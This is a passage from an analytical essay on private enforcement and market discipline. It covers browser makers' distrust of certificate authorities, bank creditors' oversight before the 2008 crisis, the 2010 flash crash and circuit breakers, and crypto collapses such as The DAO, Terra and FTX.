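Email, an open system that nobody controlled, now depends on a few companies that decide which messages most people see. A sender that Gmail rejects can still use email, but it cannot move its Gmail recipients to another provider. Google writes the rules, counts the complaints and handles requests for help with delivery problems, but it considers those requests only from bulk senders that already follow its rules.

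## Gatekeepers that refuse to connect: browsers and website certificates

Browser makers have power over websites much like Gmail's power over bulk senders. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox warn users away from an encrypted site unless an approved organization has vouched for its identity. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which organizations qualify, and since 2011 they have forced several out of the business, usually without an order from a court or regulator. This is among the best examples of private enforcement making the internet safer with little help from the law, although the enforcers are four powerful organizations.

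### What a certificate proves

Encryption is little use if the computer at the other end belongs to an impostor. A website therefore presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. The website also proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority signs the statement after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a specified file on the site.

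Each browser relies on a list of authorities' root certificates. An authority generally uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, which it then uses to sign websites' certificates. The browser accepts a site if it can follow the signatures back to a root on its list.

Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, browsers will also accept a certificate for the bank's domain that a criminal obtains from a careless one. The criminal must also divert the victim's traffic, which a telecom company, a government or a route hijacker can do. An authority's carelessness therefore mostly harms people who have never dealt with it, and its own customers have little reason to pay more for better security.

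### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder broke in on 17 June 2011 and created 530 rogue certificates between 10 and 20 July, SiliconANGLE (2011) reported, citing Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. DigiNotar noticed the break-in after two days, but the public did not learn of it until late August. Attackers used the certificates to pose as Google and spy on about 300,000 Iranian Gmail accounts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*.

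The forgery came to light partly by luck. Google had built a list of its own sites' keys into Chrome, a protection few other websites had. When the browser rejected Gmail's certificate, an Iranian user asked why on a help forum.

Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then withdrew trust from every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Much of the harm fell on its customers. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption to Dutch public services, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request.

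A much larger authority, Comodo, had issued nine fraudulent certificates after a break-in that March. SecurityWeek reported that Fox-IT found the same intruder's "fingerprint" in both cases. Browsers kept Comodo on their lists. Unlike DigiNotar, it had quickly revoked the certificates and alerted browser makers. Removing it would also have broken a large part of the encrypted web.

### How public logs expose a forgery

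After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which makes it hard to use a forged certificate in secret. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its records. Anyone can check that the log's operator has not deleted or altered earlier entries.
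3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for them and refuses to connect normally if they are missing.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner did not request and asks the authority to revoke them.

*eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* (Jxck, 2026) explains that browsers therefore accept an attacker's forged certificate only if it is logged, which makes it visible to the company it impersonates. The forgery may still work until somebody notices it. Chrome began requiring logging for all new certificates in 2018, and the other major browsers now require it too.

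### Symantec and Entrust

The logs soon revealed improper certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec's staff had created, apparently as a test, without Google's knowledge. In January 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates in the logs. Google then said Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec put the number at 127 and called Google's account exaggerated.

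By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have broken many sites. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla postponed its final step because more than 1 percent of the million most popular sites had not yet replaced theirs. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30 percent stake in DigiCert.

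Entrust lost browsers' trust in 2024 without any known break-in. Google complained of six years of compliance failures and "unmet improvement commitments", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system*. Many of the failures were technical errors in certificates that Entrust was then slow to revoke. Chrome continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates but rejected those with a log timestamp after 11 November 2024. Apple's cut-off came four days later and Mozilla's at the end of the month, according to DigiCert. Because the timestamps come from the logs, an authority cannot escape such a deadline by backdating its certificates.

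In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing and promised to improve. Within a year, Entrust had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate company.

### How the web became encrypted

Certificates protect only the connections that use them, and a decade ago most connections did not. In Firefox, the encrypted share of page loads rose from about 40 percent in December 2015 to 58 percent in June 2017 and 81 percent in February 2020, according to figures published by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority. Google reported in 2025 that the share in Chrome had risen from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020, and had barely changed since.

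In August 2014, Google began giving encrypted sites a small advantage in its search rankings, but said at first that this affected fewer than 1 percent of searches. Most of the growth in encryption came later, so the ranking change probably had a modest direct effect.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software can obtain and renew them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more certificates in use than all other authorities combined. It probably made the most difference to small sites. Large sites account for much of the traffic and could already afford certificates, so Let's Encrypt contributed less to the rise in encrypted page loads than its number of certificates might suggest.

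In January 2017, Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Encryption was already spreading before the warnings, but they gave the owners of the remaining unencrypted sites a reason to switch. Nobody tested these measures separately on comparable groups of sites, and hosting companies were also switching on encryption for their customers, so it is impossible to say precisely how much each contributed.

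The spread of free certificates comes close to emergent coordination, since a site that adopts one protects its own visitors whatever other sites do. But encryption doesn't guarantee that a site is safe. A certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a misspelled version of a bank's name.

### Who wins the votes

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. A proposal needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browser makers' (*Ballot 193*, 2017), so on paper either side can block the other.

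They fought longest over how long a certificate may remain valid. A short lifetime limits the use of a stolen or mistaken certificate and encourages site owners to automate renewal. It also means more work for customers who renew by hand, and authorities did not want to impose that. The forum's records of *Ballot 185* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) trace the change:

| Vote | Proposed maximum | Authorities (yes–no) | Browser makers (yes–no) | Result |
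|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | About 13 months | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| September 2019 | About 13 months | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, by 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

Let's Encrypt, whose customers already renewed automatically, was the only authority in favour in 2017. After the 2019 defeat, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla did the same. The authorities had won the vote but had to comply, because few customers would buy a certificate that Safari rejected.

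Apple also proposed the 2025 schedule. The maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and will reach 47 on 15 March 2029. No certificate authority voted against the plan, but that is weak evidence that they liked it, since they knew what had followed their last refusal. Five abstained, including SECOM, a Japanese authority that supported shorter lifetimes in the long term, according to Helme in *Shorter certificates are coming*. Davidson (2025) writes in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* that the proposal went through several versions that took in comments from authorities and their customers, so the authorities did have some influence.

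Browser makers also set rules outside the forum. From September 2027 Chrome will accept no more than two active website roots from each authority, according to DigiCert. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* describes how Google consults authorities on such plans and has changed some in response, but Google makes the final decision.

### Distrust in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would not accept certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan or Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a policy that requires each certificate authority to provide value to Chrome's users "that exceeds the risk" of keeping it. A large authority can meet that test more easily than a small one, because more of the sites people visit depend on it.

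A more alarming case began on 17 October 2026, when a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. In the system eMudhra used, a public key is made by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *d* times, where *d* is the private key. Working backwards to *d* is impractical if it is a random 384-bit number. But all eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one was 4, so an attacker needed to try at most 255 values. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered every one in less than a second.

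eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025, the same month it voted for the 47-day limit. That limit would not have helped, because anyone with an intermediate's key could keep signing new certificates, and these intermediates were valid until 2040. Two independent audits had also missed the flaw, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

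Jackson wrote in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the compromised intermediate certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that the logs held no website certificates from these intermediates, so browsers that require certificates to be logged could not have accepted a forgery.

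Much other software was exposed. Programmers' tools such as curl and git usually check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Apple did not fix the versions built into its Mac computers until 9 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). This is unusually good evidence of what would have happened if browsers had not required logging, because the same keys put users at risk where software did not require it, while the major browsers were protected even before anyone found the flaw. The comparison covers exposure rather than actual attacks, because nobody knows whether attackers used the keys.

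On 22 October eMudhra said it would leave the business, which brought in 1 percent of its revenue. India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering about the incident, but Chrome still stopped trusting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November. It did so because, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known keys.

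### Why the penalty works

Three conditions make this enforcement effective. Outsiders can detect misconduct because the logs are public. Browser makers lose little by imposing the penalty, since websites can move to another authority, often for free. And only a few organizations can impose it, and doing so protects their own users.

Carriers that could disconnect networks for sending forged traffic meet none of these conditions well. The card networks that penalized spammers' banks also had concentrated power, but misconduct was harder to detect. Even browser makers act more slowly when the penalty is disruptive. A year and a half passed between Google's 2017 accusation against Symantec and the final cut-off.

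The system is therefore self-governing only in the sense that governments mostly stay out of it. Certificate authorities log their certificates and accept short lifetimes for them because browser makers insist, rather than through emergent coordination.

### Who can overrule a browser maker

A company that can close a business in another country should be accountable to someone, but the procedures for holding it accountable are limited. Mozilla asked eMudhra for an initial reply within 24 hours, while eMudhra argued that the shared reporting rules gave it 14 days for a full report, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026). Mozilla's urgency was reasonable because anyone could compute the keys. But Google writes Chrome's policy, investigates breaches and decides the penalty, and a certificate authority cannot appeal to an independent body.

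Google also runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it may have an interest in removing competitors. The Entrust decision looks less suspicious because Apple and Mozilla reached the same conclusion, and Mozilla doesn't sell certificates. Still, no court or regulator routinely reviews these decisions, and outsiders must rely on the published evidence and on agreement among the browser makers.

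A law the European Union adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognize website certificates from issuers that member states have approved, and to display the verified identity of the site's owner. The law's supporters objected to a few mostly American companies deciding whom Europeans could trust. Hundreds of security researchers warned in 2023 that an earlier draft could let a government use an approved issuer to intercept traffic, and that browsers would be unable to remove that issuer.

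The final law lets browser makers act on substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which then investigates. If the supervisor does not withdraw the certificate's approved status, it can ask the browser makers to lift the measure. This gives a certificate authority something closer to an independent hearing, but public supervision may be slower. The Dutch regulator ended DigiNotar's official accreditation on 14 September 2011, about two weeks after browser makers began blocking the company's certificates.

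## Market discipline: banks, automated trading and crypto

Lenders can ruin a bank by refusing to renew their loans to it, much as browser makers can close a certificate authority. Before 2008, many economists and officials thought this power kept banks careful. They expected a bank's lenders and trading partners, with their own money at stake, to watch the bank, charge it more when it took risks, and leave if it took too many. Economists call this market discipline. Cryptocurrency developers later tried to go further and have code do much of the work of both banks and regulators.

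### Greenspan's doctrine

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, was the best-known advocate of market discipline, which he called "private regulation". In a 2005 speech setting out the "Greenspan doctrine", his colleague Donald Kohn said that the steps private parties take to protect themselves are "generally quite effective", and that government regulation risks undermining them. He also acknowledged that markets swing between complacency and gloom, and that private parties left to themselves do not always protect the stability of the whole system.

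The doctrine mattered most for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. The argument for leaving them unregulated, as given in an interview published by PBS, is that the parties are professionals and a major bank knows a great deal about the firms it deals with, so supervising the banks is enough.

A hypothetical example shows why somebody has to watch a bank. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 97 of borrowing and 3 of its owners' money, and considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 10. If the gamble succeeds, the owners' stake rises from 3 to 9. If it fails, the owners lose their 3 and the lenders lose the other 7. On average the owners gain 1.5 and the lenders lose 3.5, so the owners want to take the gamble even though it loses 2 overall.

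Market discipline can prevent this only if lenders find out about the gamble, charge enough interest to make it unattractive, and withdraw their money in time if the bank goes ahead anyway.

### The dispute over derivatives

Greenspan had opposed tougher regulation of derivatives since at least 1994, according to The New York Times. Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, standardized contracts that trade on exchanges. In May 1998 she asked for public comment on whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more rules. Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected publicly the same day. They feared that even raising the question would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

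Four months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. At the start of 1998 it had borrowed more than $120 billion against less than $5 billion of its own capital. Its lenders were among the most sophisticated firms in the world, but each saw mainly its own dealings with the fund, not the total. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse. The investment bank Bear Stearns refused to contribute.

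Both sides could cite this episode, because private firms had paid for the rescue, but their monitoring had failed beforehand and a public official had to convene them. Congress sided with Greenspan. It temporarily blocked Born's commission from acting, and in December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most derivatives contracts between large firms beyond the CFTC's reach and limited the SEC's power over them. The face value of privately negotiated derivatives worldwide then rose from about $95 trillion to $673 trillion by June 2008. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk, but the contracts' market value also rose about sixfold, to $20 trillion.

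### How monitoring failed before 2008

Lenders could not see the risks that mattered. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults, on about $79 billion of mortgage investments. No buyer could tell how much protection AIG had sold to others. Some buyers watched AIG closely, including Goldman Sachs, which began to demand cash as security in July 2007, when the investments lost value. But as more buyers did the same, AIG ran out of cash, and on 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

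Investors who could not examine thousands of mortgages themselves relied on credit ratings. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose the rating agency and paid its fee, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a rival. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Prices reflected little of the danger either. In early 2007, insurance against the default of a large American bank was near its lowest price ever.

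Lenders eventually withdrew, but very late and all at once. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion in debt, so a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. It relied on as much as $70 billion in overnight loans, which lenders could refuse to renew on any morning. In one week in March 2008, its reserve of cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion, and JPMorgan Chase then bought the firm with help from the Federal Reserve.

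A lender who leaves money in a bank while others withdraw theirs may not be repaid, so even one who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw first. The threat of withdrawal is supposed to make a bank reduce its risks gradually, but a sudden run gives it no time to do so. The run also forces the bank to sell assets cheaply, which weakens other banks that own similar assets.

Many of the losses fell on people who had not lent to these banks. Unemployment in the United States reached 10 percent in October 2009. Lenders had no reason to include this harm to others in the interest they charged, and those with good collateral did not need to worry much about the bank. Better information would have helped lenders protect themselves, but it would not necessarily have protected anyone else.

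### Five banks that volunteered for supervision

The SEC had long supervised the brokerage subsidiaries of the big American investment banks, but no agency had clear authority over the parent companies. In 2004 the commission created a voluntary programme to supervise them, called Consolidated Supervised Entities. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

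The banks had a strong reason to join the programme. The European Union was about to supervise foreign financial groups that lacked equivalent supervision at home, and joining let the banks' European operations avoid this, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* explains. The programme also let the banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed.

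By late September 2008, none of the five was still an independent investment bank outside the Federal Reserve's supervision. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies. On 26 September, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He called the programme "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" because banks could opt in or out, which weakened the SEC's power over them. Hamilton (2008), in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended*, noted that the SEC's inspector general published a report on Bear Stearns at the same time.

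That report complicates Cox's explanation. Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had noticed its heavy debts and its concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce either. The requirements were therefore too weak, and the supervisors did not use the influence they had. Compulsory supervision had not done well either. The day before Cox's statement, regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank subject to it, in the largest bank failure in American history. The programme's record is strong evidence against voluntary supervision as the SEC practised it, but does not show that making the same rules compulsory would have worked.

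### What Greenspan conceded

On 23 October 2008, Greenspan told the House Oversight Committee that he had made a "mistake" in believing that banks' self-interest would be enough to protect their shareholders, and that he had found "a flaw in the model" he used to understand how the world works, CBS News' *Greenspan* reported. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether he had been wrong about regulation, Greenspan answered "Partially", according to The New York Times. He agreed that credit default swaps needed to be restrained.

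Greenspan wanted to repair private monitoring rather than have regulators take over. Earlier that month, he had called monitoring by bank loan officers the financial system's "first line of defence" and admitted that it had failed (quoted in New Matilda, *Greenspan Says It's the Crisis We Had to Have*, 2008). But he thought that nobody could do the job better, because regulators knew far less than private risk managers. Greenspan (2010) blamed the crisis on both the collapse of this private monitoring and the failure of regulation around the world.

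Greenspan was probably right that a bank's trading partners know more about it than an official does. But a rule that requires every bank to hold more capital does not depend on officials being better judges of individual loans. In the earlier example, owners with a stake of 12 instead of 3 would bear the whole loss of 10 and turn the gamble down. In 2010 Congress required central clearing for many standard derivatives, so that a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects security from both. Congress also required firms to report their contracts to databases that regulators can see.

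### Bailouts, housing policy and capital rules

Defenders of market discipline reply that governments had weakened it long before 2008. If lenders expect the government to repay them when a bank fails, they have no reason to charge a riskier bank more interest. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example, taxpayers would bear the lenders' expected loss of 3.5, and the gamble would go ahead at a low interest rate.

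There is good evidence that lenders expected the government to rescue large banks. The US government protected all creditors of Continental Illinois, a large bank, in 1984, and the rescue of Bear Stearns in 2008 may have led Lehman's lenders to expect the same. The economists Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro estimated that expected government support reduced large banks' borrowing costs by about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007. But not all creditors could count on a rescue. Lehman's did not get one, and lenders had also failed to restrain Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with no public guarantee.

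Peter Wallison, who dissented from the Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, put most of the blame on housing policy. Congress had set Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, targets for lending to people with lower incomes. Wallison counted 27 million risky mortgages in 2008, and found that government agencies and companies subject to such policies held or guaranteed more than 70 percent of them. His count depends on a broad definition of risk. Housing policy may have added to the boom, but private lenders made the worst loans. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2 percent of the loans that Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those in securities that private firms had issued.

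Three other dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that Europe had similar credit bubbles under different regulations, so American deregulation could not be the whole explanation. This is a strong objection to any account based only on the 2000 law, and it also counts against blaming American housing policy alone.

Capital rules may have done more damage. Under the American rules of 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of top-rated securities backed by such loans. Regulators thus gave the rating agencies' opinions official force and rewarded banks for relying on them.

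These arguments show that 2008 was not a pure test of market discipline. But Greenspan's claim was about actual banks, whose creditors already had some reason to expect rescue. The period before the United States had a central bank or national deposit insurance helps show how private monitoring works with much less government support.

### The panic of 1907

In 1907 New York's leading banks had a private institution for dealing with panics, the New York Clearing House. They had founded it in 1853 to settle cheques drawn on one another, and it had gradually taken on some of the work of a central bank. It inspected its members and could expel them. In a panic, a member short of cash could pledge assets in exchange for loan certificates, which the other members accepted in place of cash. All the members shared the risk of loss on the certificates, so they had reason to check the assets carefully.

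In October 1907 speculators with ties to several banks lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. The Clearing House examined the banks, forced the speculators out and promised support to the members it found sound, which stopped the runs on them. Depositors then began pulling their money out of the trust companies, which took deposits like banks but held less cash. Most trust companies did not belong to the Clearing House, and many had given up access to its services a few years earlier when it demanded larger reserves. On 22 October the Knickerbocker Trust Company paid out about $8 million in under three hours and closed.

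The banker J. P. Morgan organized loans to other trust companies, and the US Treasury deposited about $25 million in New York's banks. The Clearing House did not start issuing certificates until 26 October, and its members eventually used about $100 million of them. Even so, banks across the country limited cash withdrawals for about two months, and a deep recession followed.

The Clearing House had several features that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements, including clear membership, inspection and penalties. It worked reasonably well for its members, but the trust companies had stayed outside to avoid its costs, and their failure endangered everyone. Congress responded by authorizing emergency currency in 1908 and creating the Federal Reserve in 1913.

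The panic also shows that market discipline can fail even when people don't expect bailouts. Defenders of market discipline can point to other government policies, since American law kept most banks small and local, which made them fragile. Canada let its banks open branches nationwide and had far fewer panics, even though it had no central bank until 1935.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Lenders took days to abandon Bear Stearns, but in a market run by computer programs, buyers can disappear in seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, although no news explained the fall.

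The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official investigation, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the investigation's timeline at length. All times are New York time.

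| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | The Dow Jones index is down about 2.5 percent. Standing offers to buy the E-mini have fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3 percent. |
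| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent and offers to buy shrink to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then begins to rise. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse or soar. Some trade at a penny, others at $100,000. |
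| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the plunge. |

The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then traded the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would try to sell 18,000, although no new buyers had arrived. The company had made an earlier sale of similar size over five hours, using people as well as programs.

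High-frequency traders normally buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that this pattern did not change when prices fell. The traders were not required to keep buying, and together with the slower intermediaries they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on a single seller, saying that the seller's contracts made up only 1.3 percent of that day's volume. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. His orders may have added to the selling pressure, but the evidence fits the regulators' account better than the claim that he caused the crash.

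### Why five seconds helped

Before the crash, the exchange had written the rule that triggered the pause. If pending orders would push the E-mini's price more than six index points at once, the exchange's computers stopped trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. This gave buyers time to respond and broke the loop in which each sale triggered the next.

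CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to FIA, a futures industry association. Prices might have recovered without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped. Individual shares offer a rough comparison. They had no common pause, and their worst minutes came after the E-mini had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and Finra, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled these trades that evening, but let many other trades at very low prices stand.

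Many trading firms also had programs that shut down when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or unexpected losses. This was prudent for each firm, but it made matters worse when many did it together, because few buyers remained. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini because it traded nowhere else. Shares traded on many exchanges, so a pause on one could send orders to another. A common pause required coordination, and the SEC worked with the exchanges and Finra to arrange it.

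### How circuit breakers have performed

From 10 June 2010, every exchange paused trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began to replace this rule with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

The new system worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening because of worries about China. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, fell much further than the shares they held, partly because the halts made it hard to work out what a fund was worth. Exchanges later changed the rules for reopening after a halt.

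Another set of circuit breakers stops the whole American stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. It did not trigger in the 2010 crash, when the threshold was higher, but it triggered four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. A review by the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before them. The calming effect is uncertain, because the reviewers were judging their own system and governments were announcing large emergency measures in the same weeks.

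China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The two limits were so close together that traders hurried to sell before the second. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

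The length of a pause matters too. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the American regulators thought a five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after major news. A pause gives buyers time to return, but it does little if they have good reason to stay away.

### The DAO and the limits of code

Crypto assets such as bitcoin are records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep and no single organization controls. The Ethereum blockchain, launched in 2015, can also run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. Supporters of smart contracts hoped users would no longer need to trust a bank or ask a court to enforce an agreement.

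The DAO, an early test, was an investment fund without managers. Investors would vote on projects, and a smart contract would pay for them. In the spring of 2016 the fund raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the code precedence over any description of it.

On 17 June an attacker exploited an error in the order of The DAO's instructions. When an investor requested a withdrawal, The DAO sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. The attacker's program ran whenever it received ether and immediately requested another withdrawal. Someone with a balance of 100 could therefore withdraw 100 repeatedly before The DAO reduced the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was legally theirs because the code allowed the withdrawals.

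The code also held the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks, which gave people time to act. Ethereum's leading developers wrote new software that altered the ledger to return the money. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87 percent favoured the change, but holders of only about 5 percent of all ether took part. The operators of most of the computers that maintained Ethereum switched to the new software on 20 July. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

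Investors got most of their money back without a court or regulator, so this was real private governance. But people had overruled the code, and a small group of developers had the most influence over the outcome. Their recommendation was hard to resist because each operator wanted to run the same version as everyone else. The remedy also depended on unusual circumstances, since the DAO held about a seventh of all ether and much of the community therefore had a stake in it. When a fault in another program froze more than 500,000 ether in November 2017, the community declined to intervene.

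### Terra's automatic stabilizer

The stablecoin TerraUSD was supposed to be worth exactly one dollar, but no dollars in a bank backed it. Its owners could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of another currency, Luna, which the system created as needed. If TerraUSD fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna and gain 5 cents. These trades reduced the supply of TerraUSD, which was meant to restore its price.

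This worked only while people wanted Luna. When Luna cost $80, the system had to create 12.5 million Luna to redeem a billion TerraUSD. At 10 cents, it had to create 10 billion, which pushed Luna's price down further. A lending service called Anchor attracted most TerraUSD by paying nearly 20 percent interest, much more than it earned from borrowers.

In May 2022 large withdrawals set off a run on TerraUSD. The supply of Luna rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion within days, both currencies became almost worthless, and their owners lost about $40 billion. Terra's backers had set aside bitcoin for such an emergency and spent most of it without stopping the collapse.

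TerraUSD's stabilizing algorithm had already failed once, in May 2021, when the coin fell below a dollar. The trading firm Jump secretly bought large amounts of it, but Terra's founder, Do Kwon, credited the recovery to the algorithm. Investors therefore took a private rescue as proof that the system could correct itself. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025, and an American judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

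### FTX

FTX, a large crypto exchange in the Bahamas, failed in a more traditional way. It secretly lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX advertised software that automatically closed the positions of traders who lost too much, but the software exempted Alameda. Transactions on a blockchain are public, but FTX recorded its customers' balances in its own private database. Professional investors had put nearly $2 billion into the company without discovering the problem.

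On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its holding. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of their money missing. A journalist and a competitor exposed the fraud before any regulator did. That counts in favour of market discipline, but as with Bear Stearns, the discipline took the form of a run that began after the money had gone.

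When FTX collapsed, Japan already required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, a rule it had adopted after earlier thefts there. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money from February 2023, while most other customers waited until 2025 for repayment through the bankruptcy court. FTX's Japanese subsidiary had the same owner and faced the same run, so the law is the most likely reason its customers fared better.

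### New laws for crypto

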